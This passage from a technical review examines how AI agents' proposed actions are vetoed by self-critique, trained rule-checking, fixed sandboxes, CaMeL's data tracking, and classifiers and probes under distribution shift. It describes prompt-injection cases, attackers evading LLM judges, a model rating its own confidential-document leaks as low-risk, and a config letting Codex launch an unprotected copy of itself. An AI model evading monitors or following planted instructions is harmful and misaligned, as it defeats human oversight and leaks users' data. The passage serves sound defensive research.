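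But Tsui planted these errors, whereas a veto monitor has to catch mistakes that the model made itself. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so presenting the errors as someone else's didn't help with most real mistakes. Tsui treats these rates as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch.

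The size of the blind spot also seems to depend on the test. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also planted errors in models' reasoning, and found that a range of models, including some without training in long reasoning, corrected them well.

Reasoning models are much less likely to correct themselves once they have reached an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how eight of them kept reasoning after their first answer on five sets of math problems. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Leaving a right answer unchanged is not a failure, so the effect on accuracy is a better measure. The extra reasoning used 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage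 points.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that when the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. Prompts that asked for a deeper review, including the cause of the error, could correct some of the failures. *FoE* (2026) reports that 67% of another model's corrections were genuine in its first solution, but most were fake in later ones.

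If agents behave the same way, a model is more likely to drop a bad action while it is still reasoning than after it has written the tool call. That would favor the check inside the reasoning, but the software can't enforce that check. Almost all of this evidence comes from math, though, and deciding whether to forward a file is a different kind of problem.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested self-critique in *No Action Without a NOD*, using six openly available models as agents serving simulated retail and airline customers. In one arrangement, each model audited its own proposed actions before they ran. The share of tasks completed rose for all six models in the airline setting but fell for five of the six in retail.

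For a veto monitor, a more relevant measure is the share of executed changes, such as new orders, that were correct. This rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and setting, but by an average of only 0.6 percentage points in retail and 2.1 in the airline setting. A system with a separate, stronger reviewer and a running record of the task did better. Some of that improvement came from the record, which on its own raised task completion in retail from 41% to 50% for four of the models.

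### Training a model to check written rules

A model can check an action more precisely if it has definite rules to apply. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training o-series reasoning models to recall the company's safety rules and reason about them before answering.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant rules into the model's instructions and collects responses whose reasoning refers to them. It then removes the rules from the instructions and trains the model on the remaining prompts and responses, so the model learns what the rules say and how to apply them. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning, in which another model with access to the rules scores the answers. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the principles shaped the training examples, but the final model never learned their text.

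In one published example, a user encodes a request for help avoiding the police. The model decodes it, recognizes the trick, recalls the relevant policy and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new training, since o1 was also better at reasoning in general.

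A developer can instead supply the rules when the model runs. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) includes an instruction that tells an agent, before it proposes an action, to verify that the action's exact target is authorized. For sensitive systems, the instruction adds that a broad role doesn't authorize the agent to choose the details of a destructive change. Such a rule could help the email assistant, because the manager's "whatever they need" doesn't name a file. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) describes a three-step method that checks a draft against rules on behavior and safety and then revises it as a whole. Dropping any step lowered the method's scores. But long rules take time to process, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) notes that a model may still miss the rule that applies.

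*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) makes the check a separate step for agents. The model writes a plan, may then write a marked safety check, and then calls a tool, answers, or calls a "refusal tool" that ends the task. During training, another model compares pairs of complete attempts at the same task and picks the safer one. The agent is therefore rewarded more for refusing at once than for starting to obey a planted instruction and stopping late.

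With this training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 87% of harmful tasks. A version with the refusal tool but no separate safety check refused only 59% and did worse on harmless tasks. On a test of privacy during tool use, similar to the email example, the full training reduced the model's rate of leaking information from 32% to 26%.

The model decides whether to run the check. Qwen2.5-7B did so on 72% of turns, Phi-4 on 30.5%, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on only 0.1%. Qwen3 still refused 89% of harmful tasks, so it may have considered safety in its ordinary reasoning, but its developer couldn't rely on finding a check in the record. The training didn't make every model stricter. Phi-4's refusals fell from 43% to 19% on harmless tasks and from 94% to 88% on harmful ones.

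Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the same structure without training it. Its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 0% to 92%, partly because the version that refused 0% had no refusal tool. GPT-4o also began refusing 19% of harmless tasks.

### A confession comes after the act

OpenAI researchers have also trained models to report their own violations in "confessions". Khullar and colleagues mention this as an example of monitoring that treats the judged material as the model's own work. If the email assistant confesses to having forwarded a confidential file, it is too late to block the email, but the manager can call the supplier and ask them to delete the file. The confession can also help a developer find a problem that no other monitor noticed.

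To use a confession as a veto, the software would have to hold the email until the model had reported on it, then block the email if the model admitted any violation. It would also need a rule for missing or unreadable reports. The model would have to judge the email's likely effects before seeing the actual ones. The confession would in effect become a follow-up question in the next turn.

Asking for the report before the act would also change the model's incentives. Admitting a violation at that point would get the action blocked and might keep the model from finishing its task, whereas an honest report after the act doesn't. Training that rewards finished tasks would therefore also reward the model for reporting no violation. A developer would have to reward honest reports strongly enough to outweigh this, and would need an independent way to tell which reports were honest.

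### The same mistake twice

The main objection to self-critique is that the model may approve an action for the same reason it proposed it. If the assistant took "whatever they need" to cover confidential files, it will probably read the phrase the same way when asked whether forwarding one is acceptable. If the supplier's email contained a planted instruction, that instruction is still in the conversation when the model judges the action. A model that meant to leak the file would also have a reason to rate forwarding it as safe.

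This also makes it easy to overrate self-critique in tests. Suppose a model meets 100 situations in which forwarding a file would be wrong. It recognizes 90 of them and proposes forwarding the file only in the other 10. A researcher who asks the model about all 100 situations will measure a recall of 90%. As a veto monitor, the model judges only the 10 wrong actions it proposed, and its recall on those could be zero.

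Supporters reply that judging an action can be easier than producing a good one. An agent writing a tool call has to plan how to finish the task, choose a tool and fill in the details, and may give little weight to a confidentiality mark it read several steps earlier. A direct question about risk draws its attention back to that mark. Models sometimes propose actions that they would rate as risky if asked. Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 rated some leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but sometimes 0 when it judged them as its own actions.

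Self-critique works best when the model has overlooked something it can easily check, such as a missing word in a sentence or a mark on a file. It works much less well when the proposed action rests on a misunderstanding. A flawed proof can look convincing to the model that wrote it, and rereading the phrase "whatever they need" in a manager's instruction won't reveal what the manager meant.

Self-critique can work better when the model receives new information. In *Self-Refine*, gains on math problems rose to more than 5 percentage points when the model received outside feedback that its answer was wrong. In the email example, the software could check whether the supplier is on the list of people allowed to receive the file, and show the model the result. But the software could then use that result to block the email without asking the model.

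## Fixed rules instead of learned judgement

A program that checks the supplier's address against a list of permitted recipients returns the same result however the email is worded. Many security engineers think any important veto should work this way. A learned monitor's reliability is known only as an error rate on past cases, and an attacker can keep looking for a case it gets wrong.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security. Brauchler (2025) argued in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that guardrails are statistical and so should only back up firmer controls.

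Large organizations give similar advice. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends fixed safeguards that constrain what a system can do. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls such controls the starting point for agent security. NVIDIA's AI red team spent six months assessing agents and found that attackers could routinely get around language-model judges.

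### Limits on commands, files and websites

A sandbox is the most familiar fixed rule. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI limits its staff's coding agents. Administrators require Codex to run in a sandbox, and users can't override this. The network software allows connections to a list of expected sites, blocks a list of unwanted ones and asks for approval for the rest. Other rules match the opening words of a command. They let Codex view a pull request outside the sandbox without asking, for example, and can block commands the company considers dangerous.

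Lists of forbidden commands are harder to get right than network limits, because there are many ways to write the same command. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule matching commands that begin with "git push" misses a push with extra options before the word "push". Lists also check each step separately. As Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, an agent might read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in another.

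Chrome limits which websites its agent may use. In the design Parker describes, the browser keeps two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Content from any other site, such as an advertisement embedded in a page, never reaches the model. The first release tracked only the second list. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, since an address can carry private data. It asks the user before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks.

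The browser enforces these lists mechanically, but a model helps decide what goes on them. When the agent tries to visit a new site, a variant of the User Alignment Critic judges whether the site is relevant to the task. A wrong approval would give the agent access to a site that the task doesn't require.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, controls what data an agent passes between permitted steps. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL combines Willison's idea of keeping the planning model away from untrusted text with older methods for tracking information through a program.

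Willison discusses a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in a file of meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but nothing the tools return. It writes a plan as a short program: open the notes, find Bob's address, find the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
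2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter passes them to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
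5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies it.

Suppose the notes contain a planted instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger. The privileged model never reads it, so the plan contains no such step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs but can't add a new one.

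An attacker could still put a false address for Bob in the notes, and a correct plan would then send the document to the wrong person. A policy can use the labels to require that the recipient already has permission to read the document, so the interpreter denies the call. The same policy would also stop the user from sending the document to the real Bob if he didn't yet have permission.

### What CaMeL's security costs

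Several research groups have run CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AutoDojo* (2026) compare it with other defenses. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it alongside their own extension, and Garby, Gordon and Sands tested it alongside an alternative in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

| Study | What the researchers ran | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | All four sets of tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
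| *AutoDojo* | Three sets, five models | 0% to 1.8% | 26% to 53% |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking tasks, policies on | None | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | All four sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 49 of 97 (51%) |

The security results agree closely, but the completion rates vary with the model and how each group connected CaMeL to the test. None is much above half. Garby and colleagues found that switching off CaMeL's policies roughly doubled the number of banking tasks completed but let some attacks succeed. In 97 of their 144 pairs of a task and an attack, the plan for the user's task would not normally include the calls the attacker needed. Planning before reading was usually enough to stop those attacks, and the policies mattered mainly for the other 47.

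CaMeL isn't designed to stop one kind of attack. If the user tells the agent to pay whatever bill is in a certain file, and an attacker has changed the file, the agent is following the user's instruction when it pays the attacker. A policy could forbid all payments based on files, but it couldn't check whether this file contained the bill the user expected.

### Successors in 2026

Researchers have since tried to recover some of the lost usefulness. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plan can "endorse" an untrusted value, which lets the agent act on it. With its checks always on, the agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attempts, both involving a payment file that the attacker had changed. The design relies partly on learned judgement again, because the planning model chooses what to endorse, but the model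 makes that choice before any untrusted text can influence it.

Odersky and colleagues have the agent write programs in a language whose compiler tracks access to files and networks. The agent receives secret files in a wrapper, and the compiler rejects any program that tries to print or send the contents to an unauthorized place. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Without the wrapper, secrets leaked in 1.5% of trials with one model and 8.4% with the other. When the models wrote such programs instead of calling tools in the usual way, they did slightly better on customer-service tasks and slightly worse on coding. The compiler's guarantee doesn't cover outside programs that the agent launches.

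Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner anticipate what might appear on the screen. Plans grew to about 213 lines with 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It fixes the structure of the plan, but a deceptive page can still steer the agent into the wrong branch. Labels are also less useful, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

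### Schneider's limit

However carefully engineers write their rules, there are policies that a monitor can't enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that see only the steps of a run so far, including the one about to happen, and can only halt the run. Let p(σ) mean that a run σ is acceptable. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

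- It judges every run separately, so a system complies exactly when p(σ) holds for each of its runs.
- No continuation can repair a violation. If p(τ) is false for the steps τ so far, p is false for every run that begins with τ.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If p(σ) is false, it is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some i.

Computer scientists call these policies safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. A policy must meet all three conditions for a monitor to enforce it, but meeting them isn't always enough. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a file meets all three, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting a program, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

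"Never send anything after reading a secret" is a safety property that a two-state machine can enforce. Schneider uses nearly the same example.

| Current state | The agent reads a secret | The agent sends something | The agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read | Allow, and change to "secret read" | Allow | Allow |
| Secret read | Allow | Block | Allow |

Suppose an agent sends a greeting, reads a password file, lists a folder and then tries to send a report. The machine allows the greeting, changes state when the agent reads the passwords, allows the listing and blocks the report. It stores a single bit no matter how long the session lasts. But it blocks the report even if the report contains nothing from the password file.

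The machine also depends on a complete definition of "send". Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the designer has to find them all. This is one reason to enforce the rule at the sandbox's network connection, where all outgoing traffic has to pass, instead of trying to recognize every command that might use the network.

A monitor can never establish that an agent has violated the rule "eventually finish the task", because the agent might still finish no matter how much time it has wasted. The rule is therefore not a safety property. A developer could instead require the agent to finish within 100 steps. A monitor can enforce that rule by halting the agent, but the task will still be unfinished.

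Information-flow policies fail for a different reason. Whether a run violates one depends on what the agent would have done in other runs, which the monitor never sees. Suppose outsiders must learn nothing about a salary file, and an agent reads the file and then writes to a client, "Let's meet at 3." The message reveals nothing if the agent would have written it whatever the salary was, but it gives information away if the agent would have written "Let's meet at 4" for a higher salary. The steps of the run are identical in both cases, so the monitor cannot tell them apart.

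A monitor can prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, like the two-state rule, but it will also block harmless messages. CaMeL's labels are a finer approximation, but they can miss a leak. Garby and colleagues point out that a value can reveal a secret because the plan skipped a step that would have changed that value, and CaMeL adds the label only if the step runs.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system has more information than Schneider's monitors because it can inspect an agent's whole plan. It checks CaMeL's plan before the first tool call, and can require, for instance, that every security ticket the agent opens is later resolved or passed on. If some path through the plan breaks the rule, the system sends that path to the planning model so that it can repair the plan. In one test, the system caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL's checks caught one, but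 the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express. The method can establish that the plan includes a step, but not that the step will succeed. It could fully reproduce only 22 of 28 CaMeL policies, because the others depend on facts that are available only as the plan runs, such as who can currently read a file.

### Monitors that change actions

Some monitors can do more than halt a run. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes "edit automata", which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. This lets them enforce some policies that are not safety properties. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) gives the example of a policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives and then release both, so the payment is never made if the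 confirmation doesn't arrive.

A veto monitor for an agent usually can't wait like this. It has to decide when the agent proposes the payment, and the agent may need the result before it can confirm. The monitor can't take the money back once it allows the payment, but blocking the payment also stops agents that would have confirmed. Ray proves that letting the monitor substitute a different action doesn't let it enforce more policies without disturbing compliant agents, although a good substitute may be more useful than a refusal.

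The same limits apply to learned monitors, because the limits come from what a monitor can observe before it has to decide. A classifier that judged every past step perfectly still couldn't establish that an agent would never finish, and a wrong guess would stop an agent that was about to succeed. Real classifiers also misjudge current actions. Ray shows that, for a fixed stream of proposed actions, the available information sets a minimum false-positive rate for each miss rate, and combining classifiers that use the same information can't lower it.

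### What rules can't express

Ray's examples also show why developers keep using learned monitors. Ordinary code can cap the money an email assistant can transfer in a day, or stop it from sending anything after the user withdraws permission. But a rule against emailing personal information to strangers needs something to decide whether a message contains personal information. The remote branches case also requires judgement, because the right verdict depends on what the programmer meant.

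Rules strict enough to cover such cases also stop a lot of ordinary work, so users switch them off. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's default limits hold up routine network requests and simple scripts, and that frustrated users move to a "Full Access" mode in which the sandbox enforces nothing. One configuration file they found always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with its protections disabled. They concede that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems, and they don't expect such reviewers to provide firm guarantees.

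The CaMeL results support this reply. Few people would keep using a general assistant that failed half its tasks, however secure it was. The reply is weaker for actions that nobody in an organization should need, such as uploading files to a public text-sharing site. A fixed rule against those actions interferes little with users' work, so they have less reason to turn it off.

### Hard limits around a learned monitor

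Deployed products therefore use both fixed rules and learned judgement. Codex pairs its sandbox and command rules with Auto-review, and Chrome combines its site limits with the critic. Berschadski (2026) adds in *Future Mode Part 2* that companies can apply their existing data-protection rules to the agent, so that an employee's agent isn't allowed to export data the employee couldn't.

Claude Code has several kinds of deny rule, and the differences between them matter.

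| Rule | What applies it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission deny rule set by an administrator | Ordinary software, before the classifier runs | Nothing |
| "Hard deny" rule | The classifier | Nothing, under the classifier's instructions |
| "Soft deny" rule | The classifier | A listed exception, or a user's request for that exact action |

A hard-deny rule, such as the built-in rule against sending data out, is written in ordinary language, so the classifier can still fail to recognize an action that the rule covers. By contrast, the software applies a permission rule every time, but only to commands that fit its pattern. Anthropic recommends permission rules for actions that must never run, whatever the user intends.

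The classifier also ignores any of its own settings that are stored in a project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise add its own exceptions. A narrow "allow" rule that lets a harmless command skip the classifier might also let through a version with a destructive option added. Administrators and users can prevent most of these cases with a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier, but each of those commands then has to wait for a decision.

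## Do these monitors work on cases unlike their training data?

A permission rule misses any command that doesn't fit its pattern, so its failures are easy to predict. A learned monitor gives a verdict on any action, including actions unlike those its developers used to train or tune it. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it later receives.

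| What changes | Example | Designs most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of harm | A classifier trained on weapons questions meets a fraud | Trained classifiers and probes |
| The format | A monitor tuned on short prompts meets a million-token prompt or an agent's log | Trained classifiers and probes |
| The underlying model | The developer replaces the agent with a new version | Probes |
| The share of harmful cases | Someone begins a campaign of attacks | Any monitor with a threshold |

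Supporters of external classifiers expect general language models to handle unfamiliar cases because they have read about almost every kind of harm in almost every format. Even Kramár and colleagues, who built probes for Gemini, describe language models as inherently more robust to distribution shift than probes. Supporters of probes expect them to handle unfamiliar cases too if their training examples are varied enough.

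### New kinds of harm

Many companies release external classifiers, usually called guard models. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 of them in eight domains and found that they specialize. A guard model that did well on messaging also tended to do well on online communities and streaming, which belong to the same social media domain, but these results only weakly predicted how well it did in other domains.

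Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop in accuracy, 6.5 percentage points, but it was correct on only 56.2% of the public prompts.

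These figures overstate the problem for some models, because the new set has a much larger share of harmful prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, while 135 of the 145 new ones were harmful. A model that allows nearly everything will score much worse on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall, so the difference in mix explains essentially its whole drop. The mix can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, since that model caught 82% of all harmful prompts.

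Young suspects that some developers had trained their models on the public prompts, but can't prove it. The new prompts may instead have been harder, and Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed. The study is good evidence that a high score on a public collection is a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar requests. It is weaker evidence about the classifiers that large AI companies use, which Young didn't test.

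### How Google tested its probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues deliberately included distribution shift in their tests of cyberattack monitors. They trained probes on some kinds of prompts, set the thresholds using fewer kinds, and tested the probes on all kinds.

| Prompts | Training | Validation | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
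| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn conversations, harmless and harmful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmless and harmful | No | No | Yes |
| Existing jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks newly rewritten by a model | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one column. Even the ordinary requests differed, with no coding requests in the validation set and only coding requests in the test set. The harmful multi-turn conversations began innocently and escalated. The researchers made the long prompts by combining short requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

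The next table shows the share of attacks each monitor missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged. The monitors are eight probe designs and three Gemini models given written instructions to classify each prompt. The researchers selected the window design. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score.

| Monitor | Long: missed | Long: flagged | Multi-turn: missed | Multi-turn: flagged | Existing jailbreaks: missed | Rewritten attacks: missed |
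|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
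| Window in training, maximum in use | 1.7% | 1.9% | 22.0% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| Designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

On long prompts, the selected probe missed 3.0% of the attacks, even though it hadn't trained on any long prompts. Of the general models, Pro missed 13.4% and Flash Lite missed more than half.

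On multi-turn conversations, Flash missed about half as many attacks as the selected probe but flagged more harmless conversations. The false-positive rates for this test are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that it used only 61 harmless conversations. If so, Flash flagged 12 of them and the probe flagged 7, which is weak evidence that the probe raises fewer false alarms.

The moving-average probe failed to transfer from short prompts to conversations. It missed the fewest multi-turn attacks, but it would have blocked three-quarters of the harmless conversations. It scores a text by the highest average the text reaches, which tends to rise with length, so a threshold that suited short prompts was far too low for conversations.

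No monitor did best on every kind of prompt. The selected probe missed 2.4% of existing jailbreaks, compared with 8.6% of plain short attacks, perhaps because a jailbreak's disguise is itself a recognizable sign of an attack. It missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, about twice as many as Flash.

In every test set, Pro, the more capable model, missed more attacks than Flash but flagged fewer harmless prompts, as though it had a higher threshold. Unlike with a probe, a developer can't directly adjust the threshold of a model that answers only "yes" or "no". The researchers tried eight other prompts, but none reduced both missed attacks and false alarms compared with the original.

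The threshold also affects how well a probe seems to transfer. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight, which raised the thresholds. The selected design then missed 10% of long attacks, 39% of multi-turn attacks and 70% of rewritten ones.

### What training variety added

In the clearest test of varied training, adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data helped mainly with long attacks. The probe's misses on those attacks fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, but its misses on multi-turn and rewritten attacks fell by only 7 to 8 percentage points, and its misses on existing jailbreaks rose slightly.

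A few training examples of a format may not be enough for probes to handle it reliably. Only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were multi-turn attacks, and most probes missed more than a fifth of such attacks in testing. Nobody trained the same probes without those 41 examples or with many more, so it is unclear how much adding such examples helps. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remain unsolved problems.

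External classifiers also benefit from varied training data. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several formats: a prompt, a reply, a conversation, the log of one agent and the log of several agents working together. They used these to train a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The classifier learned to judge whether each text was safe and to represent different versions of the same case similarly, so that the format would affect its verdict less.

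The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall with the share of blocks that are correct. On three collections in formats absent from the training data, the classifier's F1 rose by an average of 45 points. The gains were 57 points on agent logs from an outside source, and 61 and 18 points on two tests that required applying a policy supplied with the case. Performance on ordinary prompts and replies barely changed. Other specialized classifiers transferred poorly, including one that Pham and colleagues found effective at applying policies but that failed on agent logs.

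The training data included agent logs, so the test on agents measured transfer to a new kind of log, not to agents in general. But the result weakens the claim that an external classifier transfers simply because it is a language model, since the classifier was already a language model before this training and did badly on all three tests then.

A classifier's confidence scores also become less reliable in unfamiliar formats. Every public guard model that Pham and colleagues tested had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) above 30 points in at least one new format. This matters in a cascade because the second stage never reviews the first stage's confident mistakes.

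### When the model beneath a probe changes

A probe's output for the same command may change when the model is updated, because the new version can represent the command with different activations, while the probe was fitted to the old version's activations. A text classifier's output for a given command is the same whichever model wrote it.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then altered the models in 12 ways without retraining the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusals least. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models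 still encoded the information, but in a different way.

However, AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases, and a veto monitor also needs its threshold to stay in the right place. Suppose scores for harmless actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful actions follow the same distribution with mean 3. A threshold of 2.33 blocks 1% of harmless actions. Now suppose an update raises or lowers every score by 1.

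| | Before the update | Every score rises by 1 | Every score falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 1.0% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Harmful actions blocked | 75% | 95% | 37% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Neither update changes the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. But one makes the monitor block nine times as many harmless actions, and the other halves its recall.

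*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found both effects in real updates. Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probes or thresholds. They examined 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for 18 cases in all.

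The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the original Mistral-7B was replaced with the version trained to follow instructions. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, which was its largest change in any of the 18 cases. Between one instruction-following version of Mistral-7B and the next, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC barely changed. Duan's AUROC-based criteria would not have identified a problem in any of the cases.

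How often this happens depends on the update. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases, most of which turned a raw model into an assistant. In the other nine cases, which mostly updated existing assistants, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The second group is closer to how companies upgrade products. But the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. All the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

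Real updates change the spread of the scores as well as their average. Shire and Kim model an update by giving each old score s a new value:

new score = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁ / σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values afterwards. In the second group, this formula predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer tested, compared with 73.0% when only the mean was adjusted.

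A developer can detect this problem by running the harmless prompts used to set the threshold through the updated model and counting how many the probe now flags. This requires no new labels, because those prompts are already known to be harmless. Across the layers tested in the first group, this count identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and it raised a false alarm in 11.4% of the others. A check based on AUROC identified 1.9% of the cases with such a change.

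The developer can then use the same prompts to choose a new threshold. In the first group, this brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target but didn't always restore recall. Duan's preferred repair, which converts the new activations back toward the old ones, was less reliable for this purpose. With one version of the conversion, the false-positive rate still differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. The stored prompts also have to be secure. When Shire and Kim corrupted 1% of them, the reset probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

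### From a probe score to an alarm

A threshold can also fail to transfer when the model stays the same and only the tasks change. Gao set a threshold using 100 cases with harmless attempts, enough to say with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay below 8.9%. In Gao's AgentDojo tests, the rate was nearly 19%. If the new tasks had resembled the old ones, a rate this high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time.

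A monitor with a low overall false-alarm rate can have a much higher rate on one kind of task. A text monitor that Gao tested had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% across all tasks, but 14.3% on those that used the messaging service Slack.

Gao separates three claims that researchers often support with the same AUROC. The weakest is that activations contain information about what the model will do. The middle claim is that they improve on a particular text monitor. The strongest is that a probe with a fixed threshold catches enough harmful cases on new data while keeping false alarms within a set limit. Gao's two tests with agents supported only the weakest claim. The other two tests, on high-stakes requests and refusals, supported the middle one. None of the four supported the strongest.

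The refusal test is somewhat encouraging about how well the monitors handle new requests. About a fifth of its test requests also appeared in the training data, but the results on the remaining 762 were nearly as good. At the same threshold, the combined monitor's recall was 70.7% on the new requests and 71.9% on the full set.

In that test, the probe with the highest AUROC wasn't the best at every false-alarm limit. When Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But with the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm limit, its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and it raised fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit made recall much worse. The result therefore shows only that AUROC and recall at a fixed limit can rank probes differently.

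### A changed share of harmful cases

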